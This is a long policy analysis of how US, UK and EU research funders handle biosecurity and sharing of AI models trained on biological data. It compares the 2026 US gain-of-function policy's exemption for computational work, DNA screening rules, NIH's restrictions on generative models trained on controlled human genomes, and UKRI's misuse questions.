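*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a list of recommendations and does not bind grantees. One is to require federally funded researchers to disclose the datasets that AI models use in their research, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. Another is to consider the impact of researchers' earlier datasets when reviewing their new grant applications, which would reward people for releasing data that others find useful. The plan also calls for more training data and favours open weights, but it leaves the decision to release a model to the developer, so a university could not cite it as a requirement to publish weights.

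In the newest proposal, announced on 3 December 2026, NIH (2026) said it would soon issue a draft policy under which all the researchers it supports would share their results through eligible preprint servers. Director Jay Bhattacharya argued that many manuscripts appear late or never, so the public can wait months or years for findings it has paid for. The announcement is not binding, since NIH still has to publish the draft, take comments and adopt a final policy. It does not mention code, weights or AI models.

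In *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, Marcum (2026) argues that NIH needs to formally require preprints because voluntary guidance led to uneven adoption across disciplines. Marcum, who serves on the board of a group that promotes preprints, expects NIH to require researchers to post a preprint when they submit the manuscript to a journal, but NIH's statement gives no deadline.

If NIH adopts such a rule, the paper on the vaccine model could become public before any journal had reviewed it. An editor who thought the method was too dangerous to describe in full would be too late to keep the details from becoming public. The measurements might come out later, because under the 2026 form a preprint does not bring forward the deadline for sharing the data behind it. NIH could change that when it writes the policy, and could also decide whether researchers may delay or edit a preprint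 for security reasons.

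## Does US biosecurity review of funded research cover work done only on computers?

Federal biosecurity review mostly does not cover work done only on computers, because it begins when a researcher plans to make or alter a biological agent. A grantee can train a model that designs such agents, and publish its weights, without anyone outside the project considering how others might misuse it. From 2024 the government encouraged universities to review such work. In July 2026 it issued a policy that drops this advice, and it now promises only to monitor the field.

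### From the first dual-use policies to the executive order

In 2012, the US government adopted a policy that set federal agencies' duties for "dual use research of concern", the dual-use research it considers most open to harmful use. A second policy, in 2014, set duties for the institutions that do the research. In 2017, the government added guidance on how departments should review work with potential pandemic pathogens. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced all three. It required review for two categories of research with biological agents and toxins, one of which covered pathogens that researchers had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

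Research done only on computers fell outside both categories. Voluntary guidance in Section 6.2.2 encouraged institutions to oversee such research if it could produce models "directly enabling the design" of such a pathogen, or of a novel biological agent or toxin. Institutions that followed the guidance would weigh the benefits and risks, decide whether the work should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly. The guidance applied regardless of who funded the research.

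Universities faced no penalty for ignoring this guidance and did not have to report to anybody if they followed it. The word "directly" also left a lot out, since the developers of a general model such as Evo 2 could reasonably argue that their model didn't directly enable the design of a pandemic virus. The guidance mentioned results and datasets but not code or model weights.

It also had little time to change anybody's behaviour. The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace it. Gillum and Vogel analysed a two-day workshop on the policy, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers complained of ambiguous language and a lack of federal guidance they could act on. If they found the binding parts hard to apply, few universities are likely to have done much about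 the optional part.

Within two days of the order, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June 2025 it acted on existing grants. According to the University of Maine, NIH ended its support for such work by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest. It also required all grantees to review their ongoing research. The definition at that time covered research "on an infectious agent or toxin" that could cause disease by making the agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. This wording left some doubt about whether computational work was covered, because simulating a virus is arguably research on it.

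Officials had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, according to the website Legis1 (2026). They took more than fourteen months.

### What the July 2026 policy requires

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, although the administration did not release it until 28 July, as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work on a biological agent that aims at, produces or runs a substantial risk of producing at least one of seven outcomes:

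- making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- disrupting immunity to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
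- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as the uncontrolled spread of a disease or heavy losses in agriculture. This second test excludes the many harmless experiments that change which hosts a microbe can infect.

A project is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it could produce one of the outcomes, with similarly serious consequences. An agency may fund it only after an independent review to make sure that it will not become dangerous gain-of-function research. Relevant experts must consider the outcome reasonably likely, so a remote technical possibility does not count. Unlike the earlier policies, which relied on lists of agents, this one applies to any agent that meets the definition.

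Before applying, the principal investigator (the scientist who leads the project) must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If it may meet one, the investigator prepares an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional review entity, a university committee of at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. A designated university official also certifies that the application is accurate.

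If the agency is considering the project for funding, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan sets out safeguards, including changes to the experiments, that will prevent the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent third-party body for the whole government then reviews the project and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The body is only loosely "third-party", because the funding agencies set it up and its members include officials. The agency makes the final decision.

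Most investigators will attest that their project meets neither definition. The review body may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but it has no minimum to meet. If a researcher violates the policy, an agency can immediately end the grant and bar the researcher or institution from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. It may also treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Even without lying, researchers can risk these penalties by failing to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function research.

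Both supporters and opponents of stricter rules have criticised the policy's broad wording. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a news report, gives two critics' views. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight of risky pathogen research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, sees it as an attempt to discourage all infectious disease research.

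### The sentence on "purely computational" research

The policy applies to any proposal to create or modify an agent that would meet either definition, including an agent designed on a computer. However, "purely computational" research is "not prohibited by this policy" unless an entity of concern takes part. This exemption covers building models and software, and even using them "to design novel forms of biological agents".

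Even without that sentence, the policy's definitions would exclude most work done only on computers. The policy defines life sciences research to include every discipline of biology and names bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data, so training a protein model counts. But dangerous gain-of-function research must be done "with a biological agent", which means a microorganism, a toxin, other infectious material or a component of one, and the agent must be capable of causing harm. Sequence files and model weights cannot infect anything, so they do not fit this definition.

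Under the broad definition of life sciences research, computational biologists probably still have to do the paperwork, because institutions must evaluate all their life sciences research against the policy's definitions and investigators must attest to the result. But computational biologists can truthfully attest that their project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, whatever their model can do. An auditor would check whether the project involved a biological agent and would have little reason to examine the model.

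It also brings computational work under the ban on research with entities of concern. The government will not fund any life sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. This ban applies whether or not the research involves a biological agent. Under the combined rules, an American grantee may use federal money to design a more transmissible virus on a computer, but not to have a partner in a country of concern analyse the genomes of harmless soil bacteria.

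The wording is ambiguous on one point, because work that is "not prohibited" could still be covered by the policy. The policy allows potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, so someone could argue that designing a dangerous virus on a computer is also allowed but needs review. Some of the text supports this reading, since investigators have to consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, and the serious consequences the policy is meant to prevent can include an information hazard, which is harm that comes from knowledge itself.

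But the argument is probably wrong, because the definition of potential dangerous gain-of-function research also requires a biological agent, and the paragraph contrasts purely computational work with cases where "this policy applies". Agencies could settle the question in their guidance.

### When a computational project comes back within scope

In an experiment mentioned earlier, researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Writing the genomes would be exempt from review, but building the viruses would not, because the definition of a biological agent includes microbes that harm any living organism, and these viruses kill bacteria. The researchers would have to consider risks such as whether the new viruses could infect a wider range of hosts. They could probably still give a negative attestation, since a virus that infects only bacteria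 is unlikely to have serious consequences for society.

The university group that studies a respiratory virus can train its model, and use it to propose mutations that would help the virus escape antibodies, without any review. Putting those mutations into live virus would make the project subject to review, and the government would quite possibly refuse to fund it. If the group plans both stages from the start, the review happens before the grant is awarded. If it decides to build the virus only after starting the computational work, it must stop, analyse the risks with the university's committee and inform its funder.

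The policy does not prevent the group from publishing its model's weights between the two stages. A laboratory with no federal funding could then download them and make the virus. The U.S. government "strongly encouraged" such laboratories to set up equivalent oversight, but it has no direct authority over them. Laboratories that don't do so may have this counted against them if they later apply for federal money. The government acknowledges that stopping this research nationwide would require a new law.

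The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is to convene a group of officials from different agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including research done on computers (in silico). According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects.

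The group has no deadline, no named members, no power over grants and no duty to report publicly. Its findings could inform OSTP's review of the whole policy, which must consider new technology but is required only every four years. That is a long time in this field; the Arc Institute released Evo 2 only seventeen months before the government issued the policy.

### Is the exemption justified?

A design has to become a physical organism before it can infect anyone, and the policy already covers that step. Reviewing the computational stage as well would check some projects twice and many others for no benefit. Without an exemption, a rule covering all of bioinformatics could apply to anyone who analyses a pathogen's genome, including people who track outbreaks or help choose vaccine strains. They would face a possible 90-day wait and risk a five-year ban, and some would choose a different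 subject.

The review system also looks poorly suited to judging models. The seven outcomes describe changes to an organism or its hosts. Reviewers can ask whether an experiment will make a virus more transmissible, but a model that predicts the effects of mutations is harder to judge because it has many uses and nobody knows exactly how well it will work until its developers have trained it. The U.S. government requires the review body to have expertise in fields including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It does not require expertise in AI or computational biology, though the body may add other fields.

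However, review at the laboratory stage restrains only people who are subject to it, and the worry about open weights is that someone with no grant and no university committee will use them. The government also accepts, in the same policy, that information alone can cause serious harm, which is hard to reconcile with exempting work that produces only information.

The exemption is also broader than the case for it. Concern for ordinary bioinformatics would justify exempting people who analyse sequences or build general-purpose tools, but not the deliberate design of novel biological agents, and the 2024 guidance shows that officials can describe a narrower set of projects. The strict rules for laboratories may even push work towards exempt computational research, because a virologist who is afraid to run a borderline experiment can use a model to predict the result. That is safer for everyone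 near the laboratory, but it gives more people a reason to build models that predict such results well.

These arguments support keeping computational work out of the ban, and probably out of the full 90-day review. They are much weaker as reasons to ask nothing about such work, because investigators who already have to sign an attestation could easily answer another question. It is less clear how useful the question would be, since there is still so little evidence on whether models trained on biological data help people make pathogens.

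### A plan to share and a plan to withhold

For laboratory projects, the policy requires grantees to consider whether releasing information is dangerous, which the DMS Policy does not. A risk mitigation plan can limit transfers of technology, require the researchers to alert a journal's publisher before they submit a manuscript, and include "other information sharing management". The plan becomes a term of the award, as does the DMS Plan, in which the same researchers may have promised to share all the data they appropriately can.

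The U.S. government has not specified which plan prevails if they conflict. It says its policy "acts in conjunction with" existing statutes, regulations and guidance except where it expressly states otherwise, so the policy does not simply override NIH's rules. In practice, the two plans can probably coexist. NIH already lets grantees withhold data when a law or policy explicitly prohibits disclosure. A mitigation plan is not quite such a law or policy, but NIH could hardly penalise a grantee for obeying a restriction that a federal agency had made a condition of the funding.

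Applicants submit the DMS Plan with their application, when they have done only the initial risk analysis, and write the mitigation plan later if the agency is considering funding them. By then, a DMS Plan that promised full sharing may be out of date. NIH staff could notice the mismatch, because they review DMS Plans at about the same stage, and grantees can now change their DMS Plans without permission. But nobody is specifically assigned to compare the two documents. If a grantee forgot to amend the DMS Plan, the same award could require them to both publish a dataset and keep it private. NIH's proposed preprint rule would need similar care, since a preprint could make a paper public before the publisher had received any warning.

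Mitigation plans could restrict some models indirectly. If the respiratory virus group took its measurements from live virus, they might come under a mitigation plan, which could also limit the release of a model the group trained on them. A second group that built a similar model entirely from public data would have no mitigation plan. Its DMS Plan might be the only document in which it considered release, and that form does not ask about misuse. Under the 2024 guidance, the second group's university might at least have helped it plan how to share the results responsibly.

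### Which parts of the policy have appeared?

Much of the policy depends on bodies and documents that agencies and universities still had to create. These are the main deadlines, counted from 20 July 2026:

| What is due | Who has to produce it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Independent third-party review body | Federal funding agencies | 90 days: 18 October 2026 |
| List of entities of concern | The Director of National Intelligence and three cabinet secretaries | 120 days: 17 November 2026 |
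| Guidance for research institutions | Federal funding agencies | 120 days: 17 November 2026 |
| Review entities, designated contacts and training | Research institutions | 180 days: 16 January 2027 |
| New terms in every life sciences award | Federal departments and agencies | 180 days: 16 January 2027 |
| Group to monitor biology and AI | OSTP | None |

None of the items due in October and November seems to have been made public by early December, although agencies could have set up the review body without announcing it. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of American biological societies, counts from the policy's release, which moves each deadline by only eight days. Agencies could dispute the deadline for the guidance, because the policy's introduction gives them 180 days to issue it and a later section gives them 120.

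Meanwhile, projects that researchers or officials have identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research remain suspended under the executive order until NIH sets its own requirements, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. 虎嗅网 reports 40 such projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which critics consider a poor target for suspension because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Universities are also waiting for guidance. According to *Dangerous Gain of Function (DGoF) Research*, the University of South Alabama's biosafety office planned to publish its procedures and training once agencies issued theirs. Computational biologists have less at stake, but the guidance could clarify whether they have to attest and whether work that is "not prohibited" is also exempt from review.

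### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules, which are separate from the government-wide policy. The current NIH Guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have spliced together or made artificially. NIH's *Request for Comment* of 19 August 2026 proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research.

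The draft would still apply only to physical work, so it would not cover a trained model. A table in NIH (2026) comparing the draft with the current guidelines gives the draft's scope as biomedical research "in laboratory settings" that involves known or potential biohazards. These include microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins, and prions.

This limit makes sense for a biosafety rule, but it also affects who could review models in future. Universities with NIH-funded laboratories already have institutional biosafety committees, and the July policy encourages them to put committee members on the new review entities. The draft would strengthen the committees and, like the current guidelines, would be a term and condition of award. A university that wanted its computational projects checked might therefore turn to its committee first. The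 draft would not require committees to do this work, and many would lack the expertise. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH could still change the scope in the final version.

### Screening orders for DNA

Another funding condition applies when a grantee turns a design into physical DNA. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies, which can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces federal guidance on this screening to 2010, when it was voluntary. Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), grantees would have to buy only from suppliers that followed its screening practices as a condition of funding.

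Executive Order 14292 then gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, in June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP to ask whether they had done so. The replacement finally came on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms:

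- Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
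- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Violations can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility.

The policy takes effect in phases and will be in full force in October 2027.

This condition could stop a grantee from making a dangerous design, or at least alert the authorities. It has no effect on training a model or publishing its weights, and it doesn't bind buyers who take no federal money. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone. A screening program that looks for close matches to known pathogens could also miss an AI-designed sequence with the same function but different letters. NTI therefore wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed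 sequences as well.

The history of this rule offers some encouragement to anyone who wants funders to pay attention to biological AI models. Voluntary advice on DNA orders became a funding condition after fourteen years, and its replacement has stronger enforcement. But the government dropped its voluntary advice on in silico research after about two years.

### What one current NIH call asks

NIH's *Systems Biology of Infection and Inflammation in Chronic Diseases* is a call for applications that combines infection research with AI. NIH posted it on 4 November 2026 as RFA-AI-28-014. (The "AI" in the number is the code for NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases.) The seven participating institutes want to fund research centres that study how infections and inflammation lead to chronic disease. The centres would combine patient records with large molecular datasets, apply "advanced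 Artificial Intelligence (AI) and computational modeling", and test the findings in laboratory studies. Applications are due in February 2027, and the earliest projects will start in January 2028.

The call lists datasets that follow the FAIR principles among the things the research should make possible. Any centre that generates scientific data will also need a DMS Plan under NIH's general policy. NHGRI, one of the seven institutes, treats AI models as resources that its grantees should plan to share, so its staff may expect the same of any centre they fund.

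Neither the call's statement of purpose nor its list of what the research should make possible mentions misuse. General rules will cover some of the centres' work. If agencies keep to their deadlines, awards that start in 2028 will include the terms of the July policy, and grantees will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers. A centre might therefore need a review before altering a pathogen to test a model's prediction, but it could publish the model without one.

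For most applicants this hardly matters. A model that predicts which patients will develop heart disease after an infection would be of little use to someone trying to start an epidemic. But the call is broad enough to include models of how a pathogen evades or disrupts the immune system. An applicant who proposed such a model would have to plan for sharing the data, but the July policy would not require any review of the model itself.

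## Why does NIH restrict AI models trained on human genomes but not those trained on pathogen data?

NIH restricts generative AI models trained on controlled human genomes because such a model might reveal data that participants agreed to share only under certain conditions. Pathogen genomes don't raise this privacy problem, and NIH expects researchers to publish most of them, so it doesn't place similar limits on models trained on pathogen data. Still, the restrictions on human data show that a funder can attach access terms to a model's weights without a new law.

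### How researchers get access to human genomes

The rules come from the Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which NIH (2014) issued for large-scale genomic data from humans and other species. Researchers must comply with it as a term of their award. For human data, NIH expects researchers to ask participants for consent to broad sharing and future research, and to explain whether the data will be open to anyone or only to approved researchers.

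The researchers then strip out identifying details, including 18 identifiers listed in US health privacy rules, and deposit the data in an NIH-designated repository, the best known of which is the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). The researchers' university certifies that an ethics board or similar body has considered the risks to participants, their families and wider groups. It also records any limits in the consent forms, such as a promise to use the data only for research on one disease.

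Other researchers who want the data have to apply. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, applicants must be permanent employees at the level of a professor or senior researcher, so graduate students can use the data only under a supervisor who applies. An official who can legally bind the institution co-signs the request. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) requires each request to describe the research objectives, study design and analysis plan.

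A data access committee of federal employees then reviews the request. It mainly checks whether the proposed research fits the limits the depositing university recorded, though it may also ask about harm to groups, such as stigma. Approval lasts a year and can be renewed.

The applicant and the institution also sign an agreement, the Data Use Certification. Under the version that NIH has used since January 2025, they promise:

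- to use the data only for the approved project;
- not to try to identify participants;
- not to sell the data, or pass them to anyone outside the approved request without NIH's permission;
- to report a breach within 24 hours and explain it in detail within three business days;
- to destroy the data when the project ends, apart from encrypted copies of the minimum needed for purposes such as supporting published results.

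Users must also keep the data on secure systems. COGR, an association of research universities, described the security standard that took effect in January 2025 as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance.

If users break the agreement, NIH can immediately cut off their access to every controlled dataset under the policy. It can also withhold funding from grantees who violate the policy. People who build software for these repositories face similar terms, which NIH writes into their awards. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) adds that the agency may ask a court for an injunction against these developers.

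### The 2025 notice on generative AI

The agreement covers "data derivatives" as well as the original data. These are data derived from a controlled dataset, such as genomes with missing parts filled in by software, and anything else that NIH explicitly designates as a derivative. In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* applied the term to generative AI models that approved users develop with controlled data, "including model parameters" (the weights).

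Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use of the data. But they may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. They can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. NIH also reminded researchers that typing controlled data into a public AI tool breaks the agreement.

NIH explained its reasoning two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). A generative model may memorise some of its training data and reproduce it for anyone who has the model. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person's genome was in the training set, which could reveal that the person had joined a study of some disease. NIH described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for ways to prevent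 leaks. It promised further guidance but seems not to have issued any by early December 2026, so the pause has lasted about twenty months.

The notice names only generative models, so it is unclear whether it covers other models that might memorise data, such as one that only estimates a person's risk of disease. NHGRI has also suggested that grantees post their AI models on Hugging Face, but a grantee who did that with a generative model trained on controlled genomes would break the agreement. The notice doesn't settle whether weights count as scientific data under the DMS Policy, since it interprets a different document, but it does show that NIH is willing to treat weights as data when it sees a reason to.

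### Tiers of access in All of Us

NIH also funds All of Us, a programme that is collecting health data and biological samples from at least a million people in the United States. Instead of choosing between open and closed, it sorts its data by sensitivity. All of Us' *Glossary*, updated in July 2026, describes these tiers:

| Tier | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Summary statistics about participants | Anyone |
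| Registered | Individual health records, surveys and data from wearable devices, with details blurred to protect privacy | Authorised researchers |
| Controlled | More detailed individual data, including genomes | Authorised researchers with credentials for this tier |
| Controlled Tier Plus | More sensitive data for specialised projects | Researchers who complete a further application |

To get access, a researcher's institution must have signed an agreement with the programme. The researcher then proves their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct, according to All of Us' *Frequently Asked Questions*. For the registered and controlled tiers, the programme approves the person rather than each project, which All of Us' *Data Access Framework* calls a "data passport". Users must describe every project, and the programme publishes the descriptions so that outsiders can look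 for abuses.

Approved users of All of Us data work on the programme's own computing platform. Under its *Data User Code of Conduct*, they may not download data on individual participants, or publish statistics about fewer than 20 people without special permission. Despite these limits, the data are widely used. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that some 23,000 researchers had used them to produce more than 1,400 peer-reviewed papers.

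### Two models side by side

Suppose one NIH-funded group trains a generative model on controlled human genomes to study inherited disease. A second group trains a similar model on virus sequences from GenBank, a public archive. The groups could release the following:

| Output | Model trained on controlled human genomes | Model trained on open virus data |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No; others must apply to NIH | Yes; they are already public |
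| Weights | Only to collaborators approved to use the same data | Yes, to anyone |
| Weights after the project closes | Must delete them | May keep and share them |
| Public web service | Probably not | Yes |
| Training code | Probably yes, if it contains no participants' data | Yes |
| Paper describing the results | Yes; NIH strongly encourages it | Yes |

Whether the web service counts as sharing the model is a judgement call. The first group could argue that it doesn't, because users never receive the model itself. But the model's answers could still leak a participant's data, which is the risk NIH wants to prevent.

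Both columns result partly from the same 2014 policy. Under it, NIH expects researchers to make large-scale genomic data from microbes public no later than their first publication, and sometimes earlier, in any widely used archive. The second group can download these data without accepting any agreement that could limit what it does with its weights, so it could post its model online even if the model turned out to be good at designing viruses that escape immunity.

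### Why the rules differ

Consent is the most important reason. Participants in a genome study gave their data on stated terms, and a committee can check a new project against them, whereas a virus sequence usually comes with no such terms. By 2014, researchers had also shown that they could identify some people from their genomes by inferring their surnames. NIH concluded that it was "no longer ethically tenable" to use samples without asking the people they came from, even with identifying details removed.

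The people at risk are also easier to identify when a model is trained on human genomes. If the model leaks a genome, it harms a particular person who trusted the researchers and who can complain or withdraw from the study. Misuse of a virus model could do far more harm, but that harm would be spread across people with no connection to the project, and it would happen only if somebody also managed to make the virus.

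US law also supports the restrictions on human data. Statutory Certificates of Confidentiality cover most of these data and bar researchers from disclosing identifiable information except in specific circumstances. But the law is only part of the explanation. When commenters complained in 2013 that the draft genomic policy's consent rules went further than federal regulations, NIH replied that it could set expectations "not required by laws or regulations" if they advanced its mission to improve health. NIH could make the same argument for a biosecurity condition, since preventing a pandemic would improve health.

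Finally, officials largely agree on which human data are sensitive. In a draft policy on controlled access, NIH (2025) listed eleven types that grantees would have to protect, including genomes, precise locations, personal health data and facial images. It based the list partly on a Department of Justice rule meant to keep Americans' data from countries of concern. Under the draft, researchers could share these types openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement allowed it.

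The draft excludes non-human data. It defines genomic data as genetic instructions found in a human cell, so the genome of a virus from a patient's swab would not count, although the patient's health record would. NIH also proposed removing non-human data from the Genomic Data Sharing Policy and leaving them to the DMS Policy. Comments closed in March 2026, and NIH does not seem to have adopted a final version. The federal government has no list of pathogen data that are too sensitive to publish, though some researchers have proposed one, called Biosecurity Data Levels.

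### How far does the precedent carry over?

NIH's policy on human genomic data shows that a funder can control access to a model, but the same method would not work for most pathogen models. NIH restricts the human models through the agreement that users sign to get the data, which also binds companies and other users with no NIH grant. This works only when the data are restricted. For a model trained on public sequences, NIH would have to put the restriction in the terms of the award, which would bind only grantees.

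The two risks are also different. NIH worries that a model trained on human genomes will reproduce its training data, so it makes sense to treat the model like the data. The concern with a virus model is that it might predict or design something new. Reproducing sequences from a public archive does no extra harm. Because the risk depends on how capable the model is, a biosecurity rule would need some way to judge capability. Making developers delete their models at the end of a project would also be mostly pointless, because the worry is about who else gets them.

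Some of NIH's existing wording is closer to what a biosecurity rule would need. Since January 2025, NIH has been able to reject or end a project that uses controlled data if the project has significant potential to harm US national security. Users must tell NIH within 24 hours of becoming aware of such potential. NIH has also barred institutions in countries of concern from using its controlled-access repositories, whatever participants consented to. NIH therefore already restricts access partly because of what a hostile user might do, though only for data in these repositories.

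The data access committees would be harder to copy. They mostly check a proposal against the limits in a consent form, and a virus model has no consent form. A committee for pathogen models would need new criteria and reviewers who understand both pathogens and AI.

Researchers also complain about how the committees work now. In an undated comment to NIH, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital wrote that several committees decided within three business days, but that applicants to one at the National Cancer Institute had recently waited two months, against a target of 21 business days. This is one person's account, but organisations have described similar problems. GA4GH, an international group that sets standards for sharing genomic data, noted that committees' differing procedures can lead to inconsistent decisions, even within a single committee. In *Streamlining Access to Controlled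 Data*, NIH accepted that its repositories could be more efficient and consistent. A two-month delay might be tolerable in a study of heart disease, but not for a group modelling a new virus during an outbreak.

Applicants also have little recourse. A committee that rejects a request explains why, and the applicant can revise the request and resubmit it, but NIH's instructions do not mention an appeal. The agreement lets NIH turn down a request "for any reason at NIH's discretion". These limits probably matter less for human genomes than they would for pathogen models, because many of the common reasons for rejecting a genome request are easy to fix, such as an inadequate letter from an ethics board or an error in the list of staff. A scientist rejected as a security risk could not solve the problem by revising the request.

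To make its repositories more consistent, NIH (2025) told them in September 2025 to adopt standard access procedures, including standardised committees, by November. NIH (2026) later moved the deadline to January 2026. However, AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, warned that prescriptive security standards would burden institutions with few resources. It also urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments. Under the current notice, outside researchers who want to check a model's results can't simply download the model, and its developers must delete it when their project closes.

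The All of Us tiers are probably a better guide for pathogen models than the generative AI notice, which treats every generative model alike. The tiers resemble managed access, in which developers release an AI tool only to users they have checked and set stricter limits on riskier tools. A developer could publish a harmless model openly, offer a riskier one to approved users through a web service, and require case-by-case review only for the few most dangerous models. Approving users once would avoid most of the delays.

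Any such system would still depend on catching approved users who break the rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH "proactively and comprehensively" monitor whether researchers follow its security rules for human genomic data.

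## What do other public funders require about sharing and misuse?

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes Britain's seven research councils, and Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, both ask applicants how others could misuse their project. The questions apply even to work done only on computers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did not ask about misuse in a recent call for proposals on AI protein design. All three funders encourage researchers to share their results, so applicants to UKRI or Horizon Europe may have to use the same application to argue for making a model open and to explain how someone could misuse it. There is very little evidence on whether applicants' answers about misuse affect funding decisions.

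| | UKRI | Horizon Europe | NSF's 2024 protein-design call |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should grantees share? | Findings, openly and promptly | Papers, immediately; data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary" | Varies by project; tools built for other protein designers must be accessible to them |
| Do the rules name software or models? | Yes, as a possible source of misuse | Yes, as outputs that grantees should ideally open | Open-source software is optional; the call does not mention weights |
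| What exceptions exist? | Misuse, national security and legal limits | Legitimate interests and other constraints, including security limits in the grant agreement | Teams propose their own terms of access to intellectual property |
| Must applicants consider misuse? | Yes, but they can mark the detailed question as not relevant | Yes | The call does not ask |
| Does the question reach in silico work? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, because it covers any technology or knowledge | No question |
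| Who reviews the answer? | Outside reviewers, funding committees and UKRI staff | Independent ethics experts, Commission staff and national security experts | Nobody |

### How British funders came to ask

In September 2005, two months after the London bombings, three British funders told scientists to check whether terrorists could exploit their work, according to Times Higher Education's *Research to be terror checked* (2005). The funders were the Medical Research Council (MRC), the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that they had agreed to add a question about misuse to their application forms. The funders hoped that rigorous self-governance would spare researchers government regulation. Colin Blakemore, then head of the MRC, acknowledged that the measures alone could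 not deter a committed terrorist.

The BBSRC, MRC and Wellcome Trust restated their shared position ten years later in *Managing risks of research misuse* (2015). They accepted that somebody could use the results of some research they fund to develop biological weapons, and described how funders and researchers should manage that risk.

The BBSRC and MRC issued a revised statement on misuse without Wellcome, which now has its own misuse policy. *UKRI/BBSRC Policy Updates and UKRI Funding Service Function Changes* (Siggs, 2025) dates the revision to October 2025, and UKRI's *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse* attributes it to changes in science since 2015, particularly in engineering biology, AI and machine learning. By June 2026, UKRI had extended the statement to all the research it funds, wherever the work takes place.

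### What UKRI counts as a misuse risk

UKRI's *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk* covers research that is meant to be beneficial but that somebody could use to cause harm. Several of its examples involve no laboratory work:

- using AI, molecular modelling or protein prediction in research relevant to pathogens or toxins, for instance to redesign the genes that make a microbe harmful;
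- sharing biological data related to "sequences of concern", a category taken from the UK's guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA;
- giving "unrestricted access" to predictive or computational technologies that may enable risky research.

The last example seems to cover posting a model's weights for anyone to download, although it does not name open weights and UKRI does not define "unrestricted access". The example matters because work on a general protein-design model might not count as "pathogen or toxin-relevant" research, but releasing the model could still enable such research. The US government's abandoned 2024 guidance was narrower.

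UKRI does not forbid any of this, but researchers must weigh the risks and benefits when they conceive the project, and the expected benefits must "significantly outweigh" the risks. They must also consider safer ways to answer the same question. Before sharing findings or data, they must consider national and biological security, and "beyond these considerations" UKRI expects them to follow its policies on open research. UKRI therefore explicitly tells researchers to consider security before openness, which the NIH DMS Policy does not require. UKRI may require faster sharing in a public health emergency.

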